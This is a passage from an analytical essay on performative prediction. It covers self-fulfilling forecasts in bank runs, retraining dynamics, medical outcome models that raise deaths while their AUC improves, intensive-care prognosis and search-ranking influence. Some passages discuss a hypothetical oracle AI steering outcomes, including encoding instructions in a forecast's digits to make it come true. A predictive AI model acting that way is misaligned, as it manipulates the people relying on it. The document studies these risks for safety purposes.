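Smooth reactions can have the same effect as the sharp threshold at 40%. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. With retraining, a forecast that starts below 80% drifts to 10%, and one that starts above 80% drifts to 90%. The 80% forecast is unstable because, near it, a 1-point change in the forecast moves the chance of success by about 1.17 points, so each round of retraining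 enlarges any small error.

In Heitzig's example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. From there, the formula gives forecasts of 31%, 23%, 17% and 14%, which converge to 10%. The final forecast is accurate, but publishing it cuts the founder's chances by three quarters.

Real banks are less fragile than the one in the example. *Failing Banks* (2025) concludes that banks almost always fail because their finances have deteriorated, and that self-fulfilling runs on healthy banks are an uncommon cause. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) measures how well a bank's financial condition predicts runs and failures. The score is the chance that a prediction ranks a bank that had the event above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Financial condition scores 0.87 for failures but only 0.69 for runs. Taking account of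 the year raises the score for runs to 0.82, so conditions across the economy matter too. Expectations may therefore have some influence on whether a run happens, but a forecast alone would rarely make a sound bank fail.

### When retraining leads to a single forecast

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if three conditions hold.

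- The loss, which is the error that training minimizes, is strongly convex. It curves upward by at least some amount γ everywhere, so the best fit is sharply defined.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in the data.
- The world is not too sensitive to the model. The data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, and ε is less than γ/β.

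For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the third condition requires any change in the forecast to change the outcome by a smaller amount.

Retraining any two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. If εβ/γ is 0.5 and the first forecast is 40 points from the stable one, the gap falls to at most 20 points after one round, 10 after two, and less than 1 after six.

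The bank example fails the third condition, since moving the forecast from 39% to 40% changes the chance of a run by 94 percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each condition is necessary by constructing cases in which dropping that condition alone keeps retraining from converging. In the earlier epidemic example, where a forecast above 50% triggers social distancing, retraining would alternate forever between forecasting many infections and few.

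Other ways of updating forecasts also raise the question of which stable point they reach. Oesterheld and colleagues studied gradient-based retraining, prediction markets and no-regret learning (methods that, over time, do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight). All three lead to self-consistent forecasts or forecasts close to them.

Retraining can converge even when feedback is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video service that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Part of the watch time depends only on the video's quality, which Hardt treats as a "stable signal", and the rest is proportional to the prediction. Suppose quality accounts for 10 minutes and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes. Starting from a prediction of zero, plain retraining gives predictions of 10,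 25 and 47.5 minutes, and they keep growing.

Hardt's solution is regularization, which here means adding a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of weight 3, retraining replaces a prediction f with (10 + 1.5f)/4, which converges to 4 minutes from any starting prediction. But when the service predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 16. Hardt notes that the regularized end point generally differs from the stable point of the original problem. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions still rank the videos correctly by quality. That may be enough for the service, but not for a predictor that is supposed to report honest probabilities.

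Hardt also shows how to use two rounds of retraining to recover the strength of the feedback and the original stable point. But in the video example that point is −20 minutes, which is impossible. The method also assumes that the best prediction changes linearly with the previous one, so it doesn't cover the depositors' sudden switch at 40%.

### Stable models with a large loss

Even if retraining converges, the stable model may perform poorly by the operator's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that L is often so large that the bound is uninformative.

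In a simple version of their example, the model is a single number θ, and deploying it makes the outcome z equal to εθ. The loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by ε, so when ε is below 1, θ converges to zero from any starting value. The performative risk, which is the loss on the data the model brings about, is (½ − ε)θ². With ε at 0.75, this is −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0, so retraining converges to the worst possible model.

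The gap can also be arbitrarily large. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the best possible risk is −25, compared with 0 at the stable point. If θ can range from −100 to 100, the best possible risk is −2,500. Miller and colleagues proved that for any gap, there is a problem whose only stable model is the worst one, with a risk at least that much higher than the best model's. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense outside it.

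However, the loss in this example, (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2, is half the squared forecasting error minus a bonus for large outcomes. Retraining treats the outcomes as given, so the bonus has no effect on it. At the stable point, the prediction and the outcome are both zero, so the forecast is exactly right. The example is a warning to an operator who wants large outcomes, but it doesn't show that stable forecasts are inaccurate.

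*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example that uses ordinary squared error. The paper first shows, more encouragingly, that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that hold up no matter how abruptly people react to them. The method chooses each new forecast so that past errors don't build up in a pattern that a chosen set of tests would catch, such as a test of whether forecasts are right on average for small banks. The final predictor answers each question with a model picked at random from the n earlier rounds, and its remaining error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

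Anyone limited to those tests can't tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's own probabilities. Perdomo points out that an observer might conclude the predictor is simply very good and has no influence on events. An auditor who looks only at forecasts and outcomes could therefore miss a large influence. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no events, such a predictor is performatively stable if the tests include the right comparisons with alternative models.

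Perdomo then asks whether such predictors are "truly valuable". Suppose the chance of an event is always 1 percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and 1 percentage point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is right. But a predictor that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it can come arbitrarily close to passing every test that varies continuously with the forecast. The event then happens about half the time, and the squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible result. Forecasting 0% or 100% would give an error of 0.01.

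Suppose the event is a bank failure. A forecast of 0% leads to a 1% chance of failure, and a forecast of 100% leads to a 99% chance. Both have the same error, and performative risk doesn't account for human welfare, so it gives no reason to prefer the forecast that makes failure unlikely. In the bank-run example, it favors the harmful forecast. Miller and colleagues want to optimize this risk directly, and Perdomo argues that good predictors should steer outcomes. Both proposals would bring back the incentive that the safety argument tries to remove.

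### Self-confirming predictions at the extremes

A thought experiment from discussions of oracle AI suggests that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks for a prediction of the gift, then tears up the cheque and gives one pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, so the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives one pound more than the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Neither the original £1 million nor the size of the adjustment affects these results. A donor who subtracts a penny also ends up giving nothing.

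How far the result moves depends on how closely the donor follows the prediction. Let M be the gift without any prediction, and suppose each pound by which the prediction differs from M moves the gift by s pounds. The donor also subtracts a fixed amount d. As long as s is below 1 and the limits on the gift don't interfere, the self-consistent prediction is

M − d/(1 − s)

If d is £1 and s is 0.9, the charity loses £10. If s is 0.999, it loses £1,000. The loss keeps growing as s approaches 1, until the gift reaches zero. Extreme losses therefore require people to follow the prediction almost exactly over a very wide range. Most donors are unlikely to do this, because they have budgets and reasons of their own.

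With daily retraining, the prediction would also take more than 2,700 years to reach the extreme of zero, because it starts at £1 million and falls by one pound each round. A system that solved directly for the self-consistent prediction would reach zero immediately.

The method matters even more when people get new ideas from a prediction. Suppose the owner of a company asks an oracle for next year's profit. A prediction of zero might lead the owner to close the company, which would make the prediction true. A prediction of an enormous profit might lead the owner to stake everything on one risky project, and the project might succeed. In principle, the digits of a prediction could encode an instruction that would make the prediction true if the owner followed it.

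Such a hidden instruction would be hard to find by accident. Nearby numbers don't encode the same message, so retraining in small steps wouldn't gradually lead to it. A system would have to compare an enormous number of possible answers by their effects, and consequence-invariant training gives a predictor no incentive to do so. External software that searched every possible answer for self-consistent ones could still find such a number, even if it wasn't designed to favor one. The danger is much smaller when the answer is a percentage rounded to two digits, because there are only about a hundred possible answers.

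The prediction of zero profit is easier to reach. If a slightly pessimistic forecast makes the owner invest less, and profits then fall below the forecast, the next forecast will be lower still. Repeated retraining could gradually bring the forecast to zero and lead the owner to close the business, even if no one searched for that prediction.

### When indifference helps

One reply is that a predictor with no preference among self-consistent forecasts at least doesn't seek out the bad ones. How much this helps depends on which forecast a score-maximizing predictor would choose instead. Suppose the newspaper's first forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Retraining then ends in calm 40% of the time and in panic 60% of the time. A score-maximizing predictor would cause a panic every time, so indifference is an improvement. But in the earlier version, where calm is easier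 to predict than panic, a score-maximizing predictor would always keep depositors calm, while retraining an indifferent one would still end in panic 60% of the time.

The case for indifference is stronger for outcomes that nobody would reach by chance. A capable system that searched for the most predictable future might find a very unusual forecast that would bring that future about. An indifferent predictor has no reason to search for such a forecast, so it is more likely to settle on one close to what people already expect.

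Indifference works best when feedback is weak and the only stable forecast is harmless. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5% if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing a forecast of 5% raises the chance to 6%, because it draws attention to the bank, and each additional point in the forecast adds another 0.2 points. The only self-consistent forecast is 6.25%, and retraining reaches it from any starting forecast, so the system has no other to settle on. Printing it raises the chance of a run by only 1.25 points.

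An operator couldn't tell whether a real case is like this one from years of data gathered under a 5% forecast, because the data would look the same whether or not depositors would panic at a forecast of 40%. To find out, the operator would have to publish other forecasts, which could start a run, or study similar banks where people had already seen higher forecasts.

A forecast can be harmful even when it is the only stable one. Suppose depositors are so nervous that any published forecast, high or low, leads to a 99% chance of a run. Retraining then converges in a single step to 99%, the only self-consistent forecast, and a predictor with no preferences would publish it.

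## How an accurate prediction can make people worse off

Depositors who panic at any forecast are an extreme case, but an ordinary rule for acting on predictions can also make a harmful forecast the only self-consistent one. The clearest examples come from medicine, where doctors use outcome prediction models, statistical formulas that estimate, say, a patient's chance of surviving six months. Researchers usually fit such a model to old patient records, so it has no incentive to control outcomes, but it can still cause deaths if doctors use it to decide whom to treat.

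### Withdrawing treatment from the patients it helps

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, using records from years when every patient received radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them lower chances of survival and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these were the patients it helped.

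Some real scores encourage the same kind of decision. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. They don't show that this score has harmed anyone.

Suppose half the patients in the radiotherapy case have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their six-month survival rate from 30% to 50%. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without it. The centre used to treat everyone, but now treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 60%.

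| Patients | Forecast | Survival before | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 50% |

For every 1,000 patients, 100 more now die within six months, but the usual accuracy check would show an improvement. Medical researchers mostly report a model's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same kind of ranking score as in the research on bank runs. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half.

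When a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with the lower one. Before the change, there were 70 survivors with slow-growing tumours for every 50 with fast-growing ones, and 50 deaths from fast-growing tumours for every 30 from slow-growing ones.

AUC before = ½ × (70/120 + 50/80) ≈ 0.60

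AUC after = ½ × (70/100 + 70/100) = 0.70

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because more of the patients it ranked low are dying.

AUC can also be a poor guide to benefit because it measures the whole ranking, while a hospital that can give extra care to only a few patients uses just the top of the list. In a hospital case study, *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compared a model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, with two alternatives. One had a lower AUC than Epic's model (0.806 against 0.826) but performed 13% better on average when capacity was low. The other had the highest AUC (0.854) but did no better than the first.

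### When harm comes with a higher AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This condition is looser than self-consistency, since the radiotherapy model meets it despite forecasting 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive.

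Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast. It assumes that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above some threshold. It also assumes that the threshold separates patients with the feature from those without it, so doctors now treat only one of these groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

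Under these assumptions, a group is worse off exactly when doctors withdraw a treatment that helped it or introduce one that hurts it. The AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. Both conditions hold whenever doctors used to give everyone a treatment that helps all patients and now give it only to those with the best outlook. Neither condition depends on how well the model performed on the old records, so a better validation result does not protect patients.

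Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. Someone who knows the old policy can therefore work out whether the new one did harm.

| Who gets treatment now | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
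| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in two equal groups, with risks of 30% and 10%, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. This prevents 75 heart attacks per 1,000 patients across both groups. It also lowers the AUC from about 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

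Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations to test whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions. They varied how common the feature was and how strongly the feature, the treatment and their combination affected the outcome. Even when they kept only treatments that helped on average, some models did harm while their AUC rose by more than 0.1, and this didn't require extreme treatment effects. The simulations show that the problem can arise under plausible conditions, but not how often it arises in hospitals.

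The theorem's assumptions are also narrow. Real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The harm in the radiotherapy example doesn't depend on a uniform past policy, though. If doctors had previously treated half of each group at random, survival with fast-growing tumours would fall from 40% to 30%, and the AUC would rise from 0.65 to 0.70. But without a uniform past policy, we can't infer harm from the AUC. If radiotherapy also helped patients with slow-growing tumours, the new rule would help them and harm patients with fast-growing tumours, and both changes would raise the AUC.

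### Calibration and retraining

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a hospital might also check whether the percentages are right. A model is calibrated if half the patients with a 50% forecast have the outcome, and likewise for every other forecast. The radiotherapy model is calibrated on the old records but not after deployment, when only 30% of the patients with a 50% forecast survive.

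Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can pass both times only if, for each group, either treatment stays the same or the change doesn't affect the outcome. In the two-group example, a model passes on the old records if each group's forecast equals its old survival rate, and it passes after deployment if the same forecast equals the new rate, so it can pass both times only if the two rates are the same. They conclude that a model that is calibrated both times is useless for treatment decisions.

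That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem shows that the predicted outcome hasn't changed, and the decision can still matter in other ways. Suppose the centre reverses its rule and treats only patients whose predicted survival is below 60%. Patients with slow-growing tumours then no longer get a treatment that had no effect on their survival. Survival stays at 50% and 70%, so the model remains calibrated, but half the patients avoid the side effects.

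Under the original rule, retraining removes the calibration failure. In data gathered after deployment, patients with fast-growing tumours have a 30% survival rate, so the new model forecasts 30%. This is still below the threshold, so the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, their survival rate stays at 30%, and the 100 extra deaths per 1,000 patients continue. The retrained model is calibrated on the data it helps produce, and it is performatively stable. Retraining lowers the expected squared error from 0.23 to 0.21 and leaves the AUC at 0.70.

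The bank run had two self-consistent forecasts, but fast-growing tumours have only one. If the forecast is 60% survival or less, these patients go untreated and 30% survive. If it is above 60%, they are treated and 50% survive, so the forecast is too high. The only accurate forecast is therefore 30%, which leaves them untreated even though more would survive with treatment.

A predictor that did optimize over its own influence would also choose 30%, because its expected error would be 0.21, compared with more than 0.26 for any forecast above 60%. Removing the control incentive therefore doesn't help these patients. A more capable predictor might even cause the harm sooner, because if it understood the centre's rule, it could forecast 30% from the first day.

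In 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues judged that monitoring guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focused mostly on predictive performance. Such monitoring could miss this harm, but a trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model could detect it.

### Evidence from intensive care

In intensive care, a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes two ways such a forecast can come true. The forecast is transformative if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, and operative if the patient would have died anyway and the forecast changed only how it happened. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because in both cases the doctors predicted death and the patient died. Mertens points out that doctors then get no signal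 that they might have made a mistake.

Researchers can get around this problem by studying patients whose doctors keep treating them. The ICH Score uses features such as the patient's age, level of consciousness and volume of bleeding to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. In *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015) followed 109 patients whose doctors, at five US hospitals, planned full care for at least the first five days. The score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20.2% did. After 90 days, 27% had died and about 22% were bedridden with severe disability. About 30% could at least walk without another person's help.

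Self-fulfilling pessimism may not explain the whole gap. The study left out 148 patients who had early do-not-resuscitate orders, and they were older and less conscious on arrival. The comparison accounts for each patient's score, but not for differences the score misses. Care had also improved in the decade or more since researchers developed the score.

A second group of patients shows a similar pattern. According to *The intracerebral hemorrhage score*, 49% of patients with a score of 3 died, compared with 72% in the original data, and 71% of those with a score of 4 died, compared with 97%. Doctors had withdrawn care from 56.6% of those who died, so full treatment might have lowered even these death rates. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival at their centre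 improved markedly after staff introduced a standard set of treatments for brain haemorrhage, and that the improvement came through fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours.

Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists review 1,431 patients who had died in hospital after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. Most had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook. The others had died of organ failure or another arrest, and doctors may have limited their care too. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive. In 15.9% of cases, all the experts who reviewed the case thought so.

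A 1% chance is a low threshold, and every expert reviewer put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases. Nobody can check these estimates, and the reviewers had learned from hospitals where doctors often withdraw care. But the underlying data are very uncertain. Counting all 1,431 deaths as possible recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes in the whole cohort from 26% to 86%.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026). It followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Single tests were sometimes misleading. Among patients with a good outcome, 29 had their pupil and corneal reflexes tested in the first week, and 5 of them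 lacked both, which is supposed to indicate a poor outcome. But no patient with two or more unfavourable results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later.

This suggests that doctors can identify some patients who won't recover, so not every correct forecast of death caused the death. But the study had only 33 good outcomes to test against, and with a sample that small, an error rate as high as 9% could still produce no errors about one time in 20. Doctors and families also saw the test results and could withdraw care after the fourth week. Goetze and colleagues say that the study makes self-fulfilling bias less likely but can't rule it out.

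These studies all concern doctors' judgments, clinical tests and simple point scores, and none follows a machine-learning model through deployment and retraining. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of this involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts the chance for similar patients at 0%. If ECMO meanwhile improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's data won't show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

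Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop, again with a hypothetical example. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon develop dangerously low blood pressure, so doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never drops. The model then appears to overestimate risk because the doctors acted on its prediction.

The review *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) describes several ways machine learning could make such loops worse. A model can be trained on deaths that followed decisions to limit care but have no data on those decisions. Pessimistic predictions by doctors and models can reinforce each other, and incorrect predictions can start new loops. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems could take in predicted outcomes as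 data. These arguments give reasons to expect the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies develop into feedback loops when nobody is accountable for the predictions and so nobody corrects them.

### Is the decision rule to blame?

A defender of predictors could put all the blame on the medical centre. The radiotherapy model's forecasts were accurate for patients treated under the old policy. But the centre needed to know how much radiotherapy helped each group, which was 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and nothing for slow-growing ones. As van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) explain in *From algorithms to action*, an outcome model estimates what will happen if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Using the model to change those decisions undermines that assumption. If the centre reversed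 its rule, it could use the same forecasts to spare half the patients the side effects without causing any more deaths.

This is a good defence against the charge of steering. Nothing in the model or its training selected the 50% forecast for its effect on treatment, so the model is safe in the sense of "no aimed steering". But it is unsafe in another sense, because releasing its answers leads to serious harm. If the centre had cut radiotherapy by half using a lottery, half the patients with fast-growing tumours would have lost a treatment that raised their survival by 20 percentage points, causing 50 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Using the model's accurate forecasts to choose who goes without radiotherapy doubles that to 100.

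Hospitals mostly want forecasts in order to make decisions, so a safety claim that blames the rule and sets decisions aside doesn't cover normal use. Balcarcel and colleagues distinguish models that only estimate risk from models that guide treatment, and accept that the first kind may not need to account for causes. But they add that a feedback loop can arise even if a model influences treatment only indirectly. For example, a doctor who sees a 9% chance of survival may treat the patient differently even if no formal rule requires it.

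A better-designed predictor could state which treatment each forecast assumes. If the centre saw "50% with radiotherapy, 30% without", it would be much less likely to make this mistake. Scientist AI is supposed to give forecasts of this kind.

The centre's records can't provide the second number, since they contain no untreated patients. Randomized trials can, but *From algorithms to action* notes that individual trials are usually too small to cover many patient characteristics. Ordinary records from places where only some patients were treated can also help, provided they include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, or researchers can adjust for what is missing. Collecting more records in which every patient was treated, or using a more flexible algorithm, does not solve the problem.

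A predictor with broad medical knowledge could do better, because research on how a tumour's growth rate affects its response to radiotherapy goes back to at least 1966. But someone would have to ask it how radiotherapy would affect the patient. If the centre asked only how likely a patient with a fast-growing tumour was to survive six months under its current rule, the correct answer would still be 30%.

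## How much influence a predictor can have without aiming at it

In the radiotherapy example, one medical centre's use of an accurate model caused 100 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If 50 centres of the same size adopted the same model and rule, there would be 50 times as many extra deaths, even though the model and its training would be unchanged. The forecasts and the rule determine the direction of the influence, which is away from treating fast-growing tumours, while its size depends on how many people the forecasts reach and how closely anyone acts on them.

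Removing a predictor's incentive to control outcomes removes a reason to push the world in a particular direction, but it doesn't reduce how much influence the predictor has.

### What makes influence large

Morgenstern, the economist who doubted that public forecasts could come true, already recognised that a forecast's effect depends on the forecaster's authority and reach. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, the predictions of a traffic service with millions of users can shift traffic considerably. If a competitor enters the market, the original service's predictions reach fewer drivers and shift less traffic.

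As a rough guide, the share of people whose behaviour changes is the share who see the forecast times the share of those who act on it. If a navigation service reaches 60% of a city's drivers and half of them follow its advice, it redirects 30% of the traffic. A rival that reaches 5% of drivers, half of whom follow its advice, redirects 2.5%.

People tend to trust accurate predictors, so a better predictor usually has more influence. This complicates the safety argument, which relies on training to bring the predictor closer to the most accurate answers its data allow. An excellent predictor with no incentive to control outcomes could easily affect them more than a mediocre one that tried to steer people but wasn't believed.

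A predictor also has more influence when its forecasts trigger decisions automatically. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate how likely a discharged patient is to return soon. A high estimate may trigger preventive care, which can keep the patient from coming back. If a hospital makes this a fixed rule, the estimate changes what happens to the patient even if no doctor believes it.

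### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. An operator's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing what it deploys:

P = max over f in F of { average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] }

Here U is the population and z(u) is the current data about member u. F is the set of changes the operator could make, and z_f(u) is what the data about u would be if the operator made change f. The function dist measures how far apart two sets of data are. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which also covers cases where no single change quite reaches the limit.)

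In the example of the newspaper that publishes one forecast for many similar banks, let z be a bank's chance of a run. The newspaper currently publishes 5%. Switching to any forecast of 40% or more would raise the chance from 5% to 99%, so the newspaper's performative power is 0.94. If the editor could only publish forecasts below 40%, its performative power would be zero. The formula doesn't take into account the operator's goals, the predictor's training, or whether the change is good or bad. Hardt and colleagues stress that it takes further argument to show that performative power leads to harm.

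The paper's simplest case is a web page with two advertising slots. The operator gives each ad a score and puts the ad with the higher score in the first slot. A small change to the scores could swap the two ads for every viewer. Since P is the maximum over all possible changes, it is at least as large as the effect of this swap. An earlier study estimated that an ad gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first slot than in the second, so P is at least 0.0048. Ads in the second slot got only about 0.0233 clicks per showing, so moving up a slot increases clicks by about 21%, from about 23 to 28 per 1,000 showings.

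Extrapolating from one viewer to the whole population assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks. This is reasonable for ads but not for bank deposits. A forecast of 99% sent privately to one depositor might lead to one withdrawal, while the same forecast on a newspaper's front page starts a run. An experiment that showed forecasts to a few isolated depositors would badly underestimate the effect of publishing them.

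Hardt and colleagues also put a limit on how much an operator can gain from steering. Compared with ordinary training on existing data, optimizing over its own influence can reduce an operator's expected error by at most 4LP, where P is the operator's power and L is the fastest rate at which the error changes with the data. An operator with little power therefore has little to gain from steering, but an operator with nothing to gain can still have a great deal of power.

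A service has less power over people when they have good alternatives. In another of their models, people change their behaviour to meet a service's criteria. If being accepted is worth $100 more to someone than the next-best option, that person will put in at most $100 worth of effort to meet the criteria. Changing the criteria can then shift their behaviour by at most $200 worth of effort, from $100 worth in one direction to $100 worth in the other. If an alternative is just as good as the service, the limit is zero. By the same reasoning, a predictor that is far better than any alternative could lead people to put great effort into getting a favourable forecast.

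Competition can also divide power. If users spread evenly and at random over ten services, each service has at most a tenth of a monopoly's power. Hardt and colleagues point out that the services would together have the monopoly's full power if they colluded, for instance because they had the same owners. Ten services built on the same predictor could have a similar effect without colluding, since a change to it would reach all their users.

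### An experiment on search results

A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of what the user will find most useful. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the order of results affects what people click. The researchers recruited 85 people through personal contacts and email. Each installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their ordinary Google and Bing searches between September 2023 and January 2024.

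For each search, the extension either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping two of the top three results or hiding the ads and shopping boxes. It did this before the page became visible, and the delay of about 40 milliseconds was too short for people to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites. After removing unreliable data and each person's first four days, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

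| Change on Google | Fall in clicks on the result that moved down |
|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| Top result moves down two places | More than half |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Top result moves down one place, and ads and shopping boxes appear | 66% |

The last row covers only searches that normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but the data included only about 600 Bing searches.

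The extension chose its changes at random and favoured no website, yet a single swap reduced the top result's clicks by almost half, so influence this large doesn't require an aim. But random swaps help one site in one search and a different site in the next, so much of their effect on any one site should cancel out. An operator that always moved the same competitors down would do them lasting damage. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in this way.

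Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated how much of a competitor's traffic Google could redirect. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. Suppose also that the average loss for those two positions is 80% of the 66% in the table. The share of traffic at stake is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

So Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic, though the figure depends on the assumed shares. A large effect on individual searches gives a search engine this much influence over a site only if much of the site's traffic passes through it.

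In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. The researchers conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. If a search engine learned only from its own clicks, the data could therefore support several different rankings. But clicks also depended on the result itself. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did there, which suggests that Google's ranking did reflect quality.

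The participants weren't a representative sample, and they had little to lose by clicking on a link. People who click on whatever comes first may be much more careful with a forecast about their savings or their health.

### An arbitrary prediction that became more accurate

Forecasts can affect decisions that involve money even if the system behind them has no record of accuracy. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The prediction was already final, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

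No AI predicted anything, and participants heard nothing about how accurate the system was supposed to be. Even so, 41% of them gave up the certain dollar in the first study, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled Box B. In a second study with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and about 15% with a random device. Participants in the AI groups guessed that the system would be right about 62% of the time. Many of these people trusted the system before they had seen it get anything right.

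Across the two studies, 42.9% of those who faced the AI took only Box B. Each gave up $1 by doing so, an average loss of about 43 cents per participant. That is 10.7% of the $4 that taking both boxes pays if Box B is full, or 42.9% of the $1 it pays if Box B is empty.

In a third study, people made hypothetical choices, such as whether to accept another job interview. About 27% gave up the extra option when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. People therefore respond this way to human predictions too. An AI predictor differs from a human expert mainly in how many people it can reach at once.

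Study 4 tested the effect of seeing the results by having 201 participants play five rounds each and telling them after every round what the system had predicted. The system always predicted that one group would take only Box B and that the other would take both boxes. The researchers fixed these predictions in advance, and the system never learned anything.

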